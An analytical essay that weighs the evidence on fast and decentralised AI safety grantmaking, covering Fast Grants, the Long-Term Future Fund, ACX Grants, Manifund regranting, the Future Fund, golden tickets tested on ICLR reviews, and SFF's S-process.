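Comparing Fast Grants with ordinary funders can't isolate the effect of speed, because Fast Grants also brought new money, let scientists spend it freely and favoured people with strong records. To isolate it, a funder could approve a set of projects, then pay a randomly chosen half immediately and the rest six months later.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academic researchers a hypothetical grant, varied its size and length at random, and asked how it would change their research strategy. The effects were small, and Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who applies more than what the winners do. They didn't vary how long the funding decision took. By contrast, 78% of Fast Grants recipients said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely. But that question was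 about freedom in spending rather than the size or length of a grant, and scientists who apply to an unusual funder may be unusually frustrated with the normal ones.

The two survey answers partly separate the effect of speed from the effect of money. Speed explains the 32% whose work moved forward by a few months. Money mostly explains the 64% who said their work would never have happened, because a slower funder willing to back the same projects could have made many of them possible at a later date. The separation is only partial because, in a pandemic, work done later could come too late to help. Outside an emergency, the 64% isn't a good argument for deciding in 48 hours.

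Some of the delay that Fast Grants avoided came from restrictions on money scientists already had. John Bell, a cancer researcher in Ottawa, told Borthwick that his team couldn't use its cancer funding to work on a Covid-19 vaccine. Fast Grants' founders had heard from leading virologists who were waiting for permission to redirect their grants. If those grants had been flexible, the scientists could have started the same day, sooner than any new funder could have paid them. An AI safety funder can get much of this benefit by giving good organisations money they can redirect without asking.

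It is harder to credit the results to the reviewers' skill, because most of them were early in their careers, they had only minutes for each application, and the founders say the choices were fairly obvious. The NSF's programme officers probably contributed more through their judgement, because they talked with the scientists and suggested projects.

Expert panels can also work quickly. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* describes a 2020 British government call with a target of deciding within ten days of submission. Its panels met weekly and funded 52 of about 650 applications, although the pace put considerable strain on staff. Another British call often missed its six-week target, mainly because of delays in government approval rather than in review. Times Higher Education's *Covid recovery projects held up for months by red tape* reports that the Treasury and the business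 department spent most of the summer considering whether to let the research funder redirect £120 million, while dozens of recommended projects waited.

Projects can also stall after they are funded. Fast Grants funded several drug trials in the US, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them. A quick decision helps little if the project then has to wait three months for something else, so it makes sense for funders to ask applicants what they could start in the first week.

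Most of the time saved came from avoiding a very long process. The founders say that the NIH normally takes 200 to 600 days to decide. Cutting 200 days to 14 saves 186, while cutting 14 to two saves only another 12. An AI safety funder that now takes eight weeks would save six weeks by deciding in two. Deciding in two days instead of two weeks could matter to a researcher whose other job offer is about to expire, but for most applicants the funder would do better to use those 12 days to get a second reader or call someone who has worked with the applicant.

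## How have quickly made AI safety grants turned out?

Fast Grants could point to a saliva test that laboratories had run millions of times. AI safety funders rarely have such a concrete result to count, because they fund work to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened. Suppose a funder backs a method for catching models that deceive their users, and no model causes a catastrophe in the next ten years. The method may have prevented one, or there may not have been one to prevent. If a catastrophe does happen, funding the method may still have been a reasonable decision.

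### Experts disagree about what to want

Funders who ask experts which projects were worthwhile may get conflicting answers, because experts disagree about whole lines of research. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Braun thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that hadn't worked out, or hadn't yet. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out piece by piece how a model computes its answers, had probably been pretty bad for the field. He mainly objected that the people doing it could have done something more useful, but he also thought its ambitious mood had made the research worse.

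Braun considers some of that same work a valuable bet, along with deep learning theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. Shlegeris doesn't want to encourage more people to enter either of the last two fields. He might also count an interpretability project as a loss even if it delivered everything its proposal promised.

Interpretability researchers are divided too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports disappointment with the progress of ambitious work and urges researchers to change course. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that judging interpretability by whether it beats simpler methods at practical tasks will lead researchers to abandon the work that produces understanding in favor of whatever wins the comparison. Evaluators from these two camps could give the same finished papers opposite marks.

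Ambitious projects are also the hardest to judge early because they typically lack short-term milestones, as Braun says. Another participant in the discussion guessed that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate such proposals, and that many of them have strong opinions and favourite directions. In response to the worry that funders avoid this work, a Coefficient grantmaker counted about $40 million in grants over the past year to people seeking stronger safety guarantees through mathematics. It will take years to learn whether that money was well spent.

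Some successful projects may do harm. A tool that shows why a model makes mistakes can help a company's safety team find dangerous behaviour, but it can also help the company make the model more capable. Counting the tool's users wouldn't distinguish these effects, since both grow as more people use it.

Evaluators therefore ask easier questions instead: whether grantees did what they had promised, whether anyone uses the results, and whether other funders later paid for more work.

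### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

The most systematic public check of this kind covers only 23 grants. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed grants the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019, so grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched Google and two forums popular in the field, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and compared the findings with what the fund might have expected. The review excluded five more grants, worth $195,000, because of conflicts of interest.

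| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, but in the table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. Those 11 received about 40% of the money. The success rate is 65% if the six grants with very little information are left out, and it would be 74% if all six had succeeded. Sempere at first treated a lack of information as a sign of failure, but some grantees turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Even with perfect information, a sample of 23 would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

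The ratings measure how each project did against expectations, not how much good it did. A modest project that goes to plan gets a better rating than a bold one that achieves more but falls short of its goal. One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere points out that the value of those views depends on whether viewers become researchers or donors, or change society in some other way, which nobody knows.

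Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better. This may well be true, since Fast Grants' largest recipient had made the same kind of point about backing people with a record of productivity. But people with a record also tend to have a public profile, which makes their successes easier to find in a quick web search than a newcomer's.

The success rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the fund chose well, as was also true of the NSF's exploratory grants. Sempere at first found the 30 to 40% success rate disappointing, then suggested it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

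The fund later made many more grants, and fairly quickly. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that it paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, averaging about $37,000, with a median response time of 29 days. It accepted 37.4% of all applications, or half of those that passed an initial screening. We can't judge these grants by the results of Sempere's review, because its readers warned that the fund had already changed a lot by 2021.

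A quick decision doesn't always lead to quick payment. In the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, the fund said it had put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar on hold because it didn't know how much money it would have. One commenter suspected that their own application was on hold, and had just spoken to an applicant who didn't know about the hold.

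### What ACX grantees reported

Scott Alexander runs ACX Grants through his blog, Astral Codex Ten, making mostly small grants to projects of every kind. For the blog's *ACX Grants Project Updates*, grantees rated their own first year from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning about as well as expected. The later *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers the 2021 and 2024 grantees, using their own accounts and Alexander's comments.

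Only about seven of the 73 entries concern AI safety or AI journalism, and three of those grantees sent no update. One of the three now runs the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. Another grantee became a professor and leads AI safety research at a good university. An AI safety workshop took place as planned. These are respectable results for small grants, but nobody knows what these people would have done without the money.

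The clearest success is Good Ancestors, an Australian lobbying group that grew out of an exploratory grant to a lobbyist who commented on the blog. It gave evidence on AI safety to the Australian Senate alongside Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Alexander credits it with getting the government to sign an international AI safety declaration. He guesses that it moved the government's attention to extreme AI risks from about the 50th percentile of possible outcomes to the 60th, and thinks this alone justifies a substantial part of the $3 million spent on both rounds.

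Alexander also gives good reasons to doubt his estimate. Lobbyists may be better than scientists at sounding successful, and politicians are good at making people feel heard without changing anything. He had also spoken to grantmakers who had funded an apparently excellent lobbying group and now worried that it did more harm than good by taking attention from groups that might be more effective.

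Some grantees moved into AI safety after being funded for other work. A team building software for clinical trials switched to interpretability, and a candidate who lost an election now works at an AI policy think tank. Alexander almost always approves of such moves, but they aren't evidence that he can pick good AI safety projects, because he wasn't trying to pick AI safety projects when he made these grants.

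His most useful lesson for a hurried reviewer is that he should have taken his doubts more seriously when an idea seemed clever but had no obvious route to a real payoff. He says those doubts were correct in almost every case. Noticing such a doubt takes seconds. But he already knew how the projects had turned out when he looked back, and he had funded all of them. The record doesn't include the doubtful ideas he rejected, some of which may have worked.

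Too little time can also lead funders to reject applications. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 winners. Alexander told the rejected applicants that many had great ideas, and that he had turned some down because his team couldn't evaluate their ideas deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them. One winning project received $5,000 to generate about five thousand novels in which AI turns out well, on the off chance that future models will learn from them. Even if the team delivers every novel, it may be impossible to tell whether the novels made any model behave better.

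### Manifund's early winners

Manifund has published more about its quick grants than most funders, including some unflattering details. In its review of 2023, it reports sending $2.06 million to 88 projects, including $1.57 million to 27 projects in technical AI safety. It rated its own regranting programme 7 out of 10 for regrantors with large budgets and 8 out of 10 for those with small ones. The donor who funded the large budgets thought halfway through that the grants were somewhat better than expected.

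Regranting wasn't always quick. Most regrantors with large budgets were busy, and much of their money went unspent until the last weeks of the year. They then recommended more grants than Manifund had budgeted for, and it had to refuse two that it would normally have approved. Manifund concluded that some of this money could have gone to better projects, or to the same projects sooner.

Manifund (2026) described six of its best results while raising money for its next round. It had asked Claude to rank its regrants in hindsight, and chose the top five and the eighth.

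| Grantee | Amount and date | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000, August 2023 | Merged into Resolution in 2026 |
| Rob Long | $7,200, October 2023 | Founded Eleos AI, which assessed the welfare of Claude Opus 4 |
| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $27,500, July 2023 | Built widely used interpretability tools |
| WMDP | $190,000, January 2024 | Became the standard test of hazardous knowledge in research on making models forget |
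| ChinaTalk | $38,000, 2023–24 | Grew from a part-time newsletter to five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August–December 2023 | Grew from eight people to about forty |

WMDP and Neuronpedia are the most convincing cases, because researchers elsewhere chose to use them. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use Neuronpedia's tools. Apollo is weaker evidence for Manifund, because Apollo had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. The six cases account for about $740,000, or 14%, of the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting.

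*Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025), written for Manifund, describes a less spectacular example. Two regrantors quickly gave $9,000 towards an updated survey of AI safety research. The survey came out in December 2024 and got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the previous edition. A planned version for policymakers never appeared. Richardson would make the grant again, but Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, is less sure it was a particularly good one. Because two people who know the project well disagree about this grant, a score for the whole programme can't be very precise.

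### Is one grant worth $7.6 million?

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) makes the boldest claim, arguing that the grant to Timaeus was worth more than the whole regranting programme cost. Timaeus studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Manifund's regrantors gave it its first research funding, $143,000 in August 2023, and SFF gave it $455,000 that autumn. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, the alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient.

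Manifund treats Timaeus as if it were a startup and asks what its first investors' shares would be worth now. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant and compares that with everything Timaeus raised in 2023:

Timaeus's part of the grant = 20% × $160 million = $32 million

Growth since 2023 = $32 million / $599,700 ≈ 53

Value of Manifund's stake = $143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million

The result depends heavily on the 20% figure. Manifund calls it conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. If the stake accounted for 50% of Resolution's grant, it would be worth $19 million. At 10% it would be worth $3.8 million, less than the programme's $5.2 million cost. The stake would cover that cost at about 14%.

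Manifund also assumes that Timaeus sold the same amount of "impact equity" every year. If that means the same number of shares, the figure of 53 is right. Startups more often sell a percentage of the company in each round, which shrinks everyone else's percentage. If donors had bought 20% of Timaeus in each year from 2023 to 2026, the three later rounds would have cut the early donors' stake to 0.8³, or 51%, of its original size, making it worth about $3.9 million.

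The larger problem is that the calculation measures value by how much another funder later decided to spend, and better assumptions wouldn't fix that. Coefficient's $160 million is a cost, and the research it pays for has barely begun. By this measure, Manifund's grant will look just as profitable even if Coefficient has made a mistake. Someone who agrees with Shlegeris about interpretability might even think that Timaeus's growth made an early mistake bigger.

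Later funding is some evidence that an early grant was wise. Coefficient could look at three years of work done after Manifund's regrantors made their choice, including numerous papers and talks at three leading AI companies. But the two decisions weren't independent, and a later funder's approval is a poor test of an early grant that helped persuade that funder. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, told Richardson he was pretty sure that Manifund's public support had played a significant role in winning money from SFF and others.

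The calculation also gives Manifund credit for work that would probably have happened anyway. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got its other funding without Manifund's money, which helped it start several months sooner. That earlier start is the grant's most likely effect, and it could still be worth far more than $143,000. Manifund cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead when it fully automates its research, and concludes that starting a safety project three months earlier is really valuable. But starting a project three months earlier in 2023 only adds three months of results by then, and doesn't lengthen the company's lead.

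Finally, Manifund chose Timaeus as an example because it had done so well. Manifund argues, correctly, that a few successes can prove the value of a programme whose returns come mostly from rare hits. One grant worth more than the whole budget would make up for any number of harmless failures. But it wouldn't show that the regrantors are good at choosing. AI safety funding grew enormously after 2023, and anyone who had backed dozens of new projects that year would probably have funded something that later became big.

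### The Future Fund's 262 grants

The largest test of fast grantmaking in AI safety was the Future Fund, which lasted less than a year. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund opened in late February 2022 and took applications until 21 March. By the end of June, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including about $20 million for AI, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022).

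| Route | All grants | All money | AI grants | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |

The fund gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Staff checked their recommendations for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund approved one grant in 24 hours, and a law student with an offer from a law firm went to work on biosecurity instead. But more than half of the regrantors hadn't made a grant by the end of June.

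The Future Fund's open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund supported 4% of them. Beckstead (2022) says in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* that two people reviewed every application and that two or more outside experts also looked at most of those the fund supported. That is much more review than Fast Grants gave. The fund saved time by drawing on more than a dozen outside advisers and by sending almost no feedback to rejected applicants.

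The first reviewers seem to have settled most of these decisions. They gave 20% of applications at least 6 out of 10, and the fund supported 18% of those, or about 60 of the 69 winners. Another 23% scored at least 4 but less than 6, and only about five of those roughly 390 applications won. This was an efficient use of experts' time if the first reviewers were right, but the fund never found out whether they were, because it didn't check what happened to the applications they scored low.

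Beckstead and colleagues thought the regranting had gone well. Most of the regrants went to opportunities they wouldn't otherwise have known about, and each dollar took less than half as much staff time as in the open call. They would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants by dollar value, even without giving the regrantors' judgment extra weight. That figure measures agreement, and the fund had chosen regrantors who shared its values, so it is weak evidence that the grants turned out well.

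The open call did worse than the fund had expected because few new founders came forward to start projects in its main areas. The fund wrote that it was too early to answer most questions about results. It planned a systematic review after the regranting trial ended in the autumn.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, before the fund had published one. The fraud behind the collapse concerns where the money came from, so it isn't evidence that the fund's reviewers chose badly. But the collapse disrupted funding across the field, which makes their choices harder to evaluate. Manifund recalls that other funders became especially slow to make decisions. If a project the fund had supported closed in 2023, the idea may have been poor, or the founder may have lost a promised payment and not found another funder in time.

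Four years later, the evidence on how the grants turned out is still little more than anecdote. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) asked for specific mistakes other than the fraud. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, thought the major errors were missed opportunities rather than bad grants. He also wondered whether the fund had been right to keep its regrantors' identities secret, which Manifund does not do. Young had heard that some groups of friends performed for the regrantors among them, and that one regrantor had favoured people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand, and only two people had commented on the thread, but they suggest that a 72-hour check for conflicts of interest will miss conflicts that nobody declares.

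### The rapid schemes of 2026

Several funders began offering quick, small grants for AI safety in 2026. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026) prioritizes speed and wants to decide on applications within weeks. The grants range from $5,000 to $50,000, which large funders find hard to evaluate at a reasonable cost. The first round had a budget of $1 million, and the team hoped to distribute about $1 million every month if it went well.

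According to Manifund (2026), which handles the payments, applicants who wanted a priority review had to apply by 13 July, and the three reviewers were to finish by 28 July. Someone who applied on the deadline would wait at most 15 days if the reviewers kept to this timetable, but there don't seem to be any public figures on whether they did. Grantees must post an update every quarter, so the first updates were due around the end of October. These may show whether grantees have started work, but it is too early for them to show much about whether the work was useful.

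$1 million pays for 20 grants at the maximum size and 200 at the minimum. Monthly rounds of $1 million would soon give evaluators far more cases than Sempere had. Applications, reviews and decisions are mostly public, which should make a later evaluation much easier. But Brooks mentions the risk that, because of this openness, applicants will learn to tailor their applications to please the audience and the site will turn into a popularity contest.

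Leo Gao runs an even simpler microgrant scheme, which Manifund says he launched the same day he asked it for help with the logistics. He looks for unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support, and had made ten grants of $10,000 by the summer, mostly for technical AI safety. Manifund doesn't say how long he took to decide each grant, so the quick launch doesn't show that his decisions were quick. The projects he favors also take the longest to show results, and he may have chosen well even if nine of the ten produce nothing.

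Manifund also recommends two other funders for their speed, BlueDot's Rapid Grants and Jueyan Zhang's AISTOF. It doesn't say how quickly either decides or what their grants have achieved. Its recommendation is a reasonable reason to apply, but a donor can't judge from it how well these funders choose grants.

Any of these schemes could, with almost no effort, publish two numbers that would help applicants: the median time from application to decision, and the time within which 90% of applicants hear back. The second matters because a few very long waits hardly affect a median. The Long-Term Future Fund's median was 29 days, but at least one of its applicants was still waiting after four months.

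### What happened to the people who were turned down?

These reviews are almost entirely about people who received grants. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested asking rejected ACX applicants whether they had made meaningful progress anyway. Their answers would help a funder find out how many good projects it misses and would show how much difference the grants made. If half of the winners finished their projects, but 45% of similar rejected applicants did too, the grants made much less difference than the winners' record suggests.

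Rejected applicants who resemble the funded ones are hard to find. Applicants near the funding line are the best candidates, because reviewers thought them almost equally good. The Future Fund could have compared funded and rejected applicants whom its first reviewers had rated the same. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold some grants it had already judged good enough to fund. An evaluator could compare the best of these with the weakest of the grants that went ahead.

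An evaluator should ask each rejected applicant at least whether they did the work, when they started, and who paid. If most found another funder within three months, a fast grant speeds up the work by about three months, as one probably did for Timaeus. Applicants whose projects failed are less likely to answer, so the evaluator would also need to search for work by those who don't reply, and search just as hard for work by grantees.

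Such a study would need about 170 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 35%. Sempere's 23 grants and Gao's ten are much too few. The Long-Term Future Fund's 327 grants would be enough, and its acceptance rate implies roughly 550 rejections over the same 16 months.

The Future Fund partly randomised who got a budget to make grants and who could only recommend them. Comparing the two groups' grants a few years later could have shown whether the freedom to spend led to better choices, but there is no sign that anyone has made this comparison.

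Manifund's record may be the easiest place to start, because its 2023 open call drew 150 public proposals and Manifund lists all its regrants online. Someone with no stake in the programme could remove the names and funding history from the proposals and give them, with the projects' later results, to a few researchers who disagree about interpretability. They could then ask the researchers which projects they would be glad to have paid for.

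## Should one enthusiastic person be able to fund a project?

If one of those researchers loved a project and two saw no value in it, its average mark would be mediocre, and most funders turn down proposals with mediocre marks. A golden ticket, which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, could save it. Regranting removes the panel altogether. Supporters of both argue that an informed enthusiast sometimes sees value that an average hides, and one person can also decide faster than a committee.

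Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has used golden tickets since 2017 in its Villum Experiment programme, where each reviewer can guarantee funding for one proposal per round. The NSF described a similar vote in 2023, and its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year proposes trials across the agency. There is no evidence yet that golden tickets help either funder pick better research. According to Wang, the published study of Villum's scheme used interviews and surveys to learn how grantees saw risk, and the NSF's proposal includes no outcome evaluation.

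Reviewers with golden tickets would have plenty of rejected proposals to choose from. In four sections of a Swiss National Science Foundation call, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one reviewer whose vote was above the funding line.

Those reviewers may have known something, or they may just have been generous that day. Suppose every score equals the proposal's quality plus an independent error, and the errors follow the same bell curve for every reviewer. Then the average contains all the information the scores give about quality. A proposal scored 8, 4, 4 and 4 has the same expected quality as one scored 5 by all four reviewers, and the 8 just has the largest error. A ticket helps if some reviewers know more about a particular proposal than their colleagues and realise that they do. It could also help if proposals that divide reviewers have more extreme results, because a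 funder might accept worse results on average in return for a few big successes.

The evidence on that last point is mixed. Wang cites an experiment by Gallo and Schmaling (2022) in which 605 experienced reviewers disagreed more about riskier mock proposals. But Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) found that reviewers at 49 journals disagreed about as much over conventional papers as over novel ones.

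### Ten thousand rejected papers

In September 2026, Wang tested the idea on submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for rejected papers. The main analysis covers 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020, when the conference used a different scale. Wang asked which of these papers the conference should have accepted if it had had room for a few more. A budget of 10% adds places equal to a tenth of the papers accepted each year, or 686 places across all the years.

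Wang compared four ways of filling them with a lottery among all the rejected papers. Three invented papers show how the rules differ.

| Invented scores | Panel mean | Highest score | Gap between top two | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild approval: 6, 6, 5, 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Lone supporter: 8, 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Lone critic: 6, 6, 6, 2 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The gap between a paper's top two scores measures lone support, which golden tickets rely on. Wang ranked papers by this gap after removing the part that could be predicted linearly from the panel's mean score and the number of reviewers. The outcome was each paper's citation percentile among submissions from the same year, based on two years of citations.

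| Rule, at a 10% budget | Percentile points above a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Variance | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Lone support | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Ranking by panel mean beat ranking by lone support by 7.75 percentile points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Lone support did about as well as a lottery. Wang counted two rules as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference stayed within five points either way. Lone support and the lottery met that standard at this budget but not at a budget of 5%. Wang chose the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results, so the finding of equivalence warrants some caution.

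The 7.75-point gap combines the panel mean's 6.63-point lead over a lottery with lone support's 1.12-point shortfall, which could easily be chance. Wang had removed the panel mean from the lone-support score, so that score lacked the most useful information in the reviews. Most of the gap therefore reflects how informative a rejected paper's average score is, and it shouldn't be read as the harm a golden ticket would do.

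The highest-score rule is probably closer to how people would use a ticket, because a reviewer will want to use it on a favourite whether the other reviewers hated the proposal or mildly liked it. This rule came within about one point of the panel mean. But its advantage over a lottery disappeared once Wang adjusted it for the panel mean, so it seems to work mainly because papers with one very high score tend to have decent averages too. A funder that handed out tickets might lose little compared with funding the next proposals on its ranked list, but these data give no reason to expect a gain.

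Wang also matched rejected papers from the same year that had the same average score and number of reviewers. One paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it high enough for acceptance, and the other had none. Across the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the supported papers were 0.17 percentile points ahead, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76. This is the most direct of the comparisons because it holds the average score fixed instead of adjusting for it linearly. However, 62% of all the rejected papers had at least one such reviewer, so a funder can't learn much from this kind of support. A reviewer with a single ticket would have to be more selective.

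Variance did better than lone support by 3.02 points, with an interval from 0.51 to 5.98. Variance is high when a paper has a lone critic as well as when it has a lone supporter, so perhaps funders should worry more about good work being rejected because of one harsh reviewer. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Wang adjusted lone support for the panel mean but didn't adjust variance, and variance didn't clearly beat a lottery either. Still, with little extra work, an AI safety fund could have someone reread proposals that were rejected because of one very low score.

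### What the scores leave out

Citation records exist for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. Wang tried three assumptions about the rest, including one that put them all in the lowest percentile. Under all three, choosing by the panel's mean score beat a lottery by between 5.05 and 9.88 points, while choosing by lone support did slightly worse than a lottery. The conclusion could change if the missing papers are the ones that lone supporters were right about, but there is no particular reason to think they are.

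Measuring outcomes by citation percentile is a bigger problem. Percentiles compress the top of the range, so a paper that founded a new field counts for hardly more than one that was merely popular. Supporters of golden tickets justify them by the rare huge success, which would barely change an average of percentiles. Citations may also favour papers with broad appeal, and a good average score from a panel indicates roughly the same thing. A lone supporter of useful but little-cited safety work would therefore look wrong by this measure.

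ICLR's reviewers were also scoring finished papers. A lone supporter of a grant proposal may know something that isn't in the proposal and that no other reviewer has heard, such as that the applicant rescued a failing project last year. Such knowledge matters much less when reviewers can read the finished work.

Finally, none of these reviewers used a golden ticket. A reviewer can give more than one 8, and Wang couldn't see whether anyone who gave an 8 would also have used their only ticket. Among accepted NeurIPS papers, reviewers' confidence predicted citations better than their scores did, so a ticket might contain information that a score doesn't. Villum could test this with its records of real tickets, which go back to 2017, but it would need a fair comparison because proposals that received a ticket differ from the rest.

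### Directors who choose

Programme directors at the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US government agency, have more freedom than a reviewer with one ticket, because they choose which proposals to fund and the agency's reviewers only comment. Wang reports that Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that directors favoured proposals that divided the reviewers and ones that reviewers called creative. The resulting projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term.

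This result seems more favourable to proposals that divide reviewers than the ICLR result does, but both can be right. A formula takes every paper with a big gap between its scores, whereas a director can ask why the reviewers disagree and back the proposal only if the critic seems to have missed something. So Goldstein and Kearney were partly measuring the directors' own judgement.

But "not significantly worse" is a modest result for a method meant to find exceptional work, and short-term performance is a poor guide to whether an unusual energy technology will matter in fifteen years. The study also didn't compare the directors' choices with what the same money would have achieved under another rule, such as following the panel's ranking. The results suggest that discretion is fairly safe, but they don't show that it works better than such a rule.

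Patience from funders may do more for ambitious research than any change in who decides what to fund. Wang considers a study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work. The scheme they examined tolerated failure over a long period.

### Several enthusiasts with a budget each

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses the S-process, which lets evaluators disagree and doesn't average their opinions. Each evaluator draws a curve for every organisation, showing the value of each additional dollar it might receive (Mowshowitz 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*). A new research group's first $100,000 might be worth a lot and its fifth $100,000 much less. The evaluators then take turns giving money wherever their own curves show the next dollar is worth most.

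Funders also draw curves, but theirs show how much money they want to entrust to each evaluator. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators (called recommenders) discuss their views and update their curves until the end of the last meeting, while funders adjust how much they defer to each one.

Suppose funders entrust three evaluators with $1 million each. One ranks a $200,000 project first, and the other two think it is worthless. A panel that averaged their opinions would reject it. Under the S-process, the project gets its $200,000, and its supporter has $800,000 left for other projects. If a second evaluator had also ranked it first, each would have paid $100,000.

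An evaluator who gives more money to one project has less left for others, whereas a reviewer can score a project 9 instead of 6 without giving anything up. A funder who finds an evaluator's reasons unconvincing can also give that evaluator less money to allocate. In principle, this is a better design than a golden ticket, which gives a careless reviewer as much influence as a careful one.

SFF's version has been hard to use. A recommender from its 2026 round likes the basic idea but complains in *SFF is very suboptimal* about buggy software, long applications and far more work than the promised 30 hours. One task was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and score each for interest, which left 18 to 24 seconds per application. The recommender didn't read any application in full and says many colleagues relied on AI summaries.

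SFF's organiser replied that recommenders divided the proposals among themselves, and each had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200. Even so, 30 hours spread over 50 proposals is 36 minutes each, before subtracting time for any meetings. Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, has sometimes spent several times the official 30 hours and still felt very short of time.

The curves can also misstate what people think, so a funder who trusts someone's judgement can still end up following a badly drawn curve. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, an experienced recommender's curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The recommender changed some of them after the author objected. A recommender, possibly the same one, says the figures made more sense in context.

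Letting each person decide separately also doesn't save time if everyone has to wait for the same round. SFF's round happens once a year and takes five months from the application deadline to the funding decisions. *SFF is very suboptimal* guesses that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money. This is an insider's impression, but it suggests that how the system is run matters at least as much as whether people decide separately.

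Lightcone Commons runs the S-process for a wider group of funders. Its first round closed to applications in late August 2026 and aimed to recommend grants by about 23 October, two months later instead of five. Mowshowitz expected it to distribute around $20 million. It will take years to find out whether the grants were good, so for now the first round is evidence only that the platform can get several funders and evaluators through the process.

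Applying to Lightcone Commons takes less effort than applying to SFF. *Apply for funding* asks applicants to describe the project, how they would use the money, who is involved and some logistical details. They can keep editing after they submit, which is useful because plans in this field change within months. Evaluators can also recommend organisations that never applied.

The most important change is that evaluators no longer have to look at every application. Mowshowitz planned to skip any outside his main areas of interest. This should improve the judgement behind each recommendation, but a proposal on a subject that no evaluator follows might not be read seriously. The S-process protects an unusual project only if the one evaluator who would appreciate it reads the application.

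This approach also requires funders to judge evaluators instead of proposals. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, funders can see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money, so they can check whether an evaluator's reasoning makes sense. They can't check whether the evaluator's past choices turned out better than a rival's, because hardly anyone has those results. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, or $100,000 on $5 million. The fee should attract good people, but they earn it by persuading funders, whether or not the research later succeeds.

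### When one signature is enough

To move quickly, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relies on "speculation granters", who can each approve grants alone. They approved over $8 million in April and May 2026, according to the organiser's reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*. The full process then considers the same organisations for more money. In some cases in 2025, the early grant exceeded the amount the recommenders later chose, and SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts the total excess at $590,000. This total indicates how much the recommenders disagreed with the quick decisions, but it is weak evidence that those decisions were right, because the earlier endorsements may have influenced the recommenders.

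Lightcone Commons plans something similar. If one of its direct grantors gives a project $10,000 and the next round also backs it, the first $10,000 from the round goes back into the grantor's budget. Grantors can therefore keep making grants only if their choices regularly convince the other evaluators. But a grantor can also keep the budget full by predicting what those evaluators like, which defeats the purpose of looking for projects they would miss.

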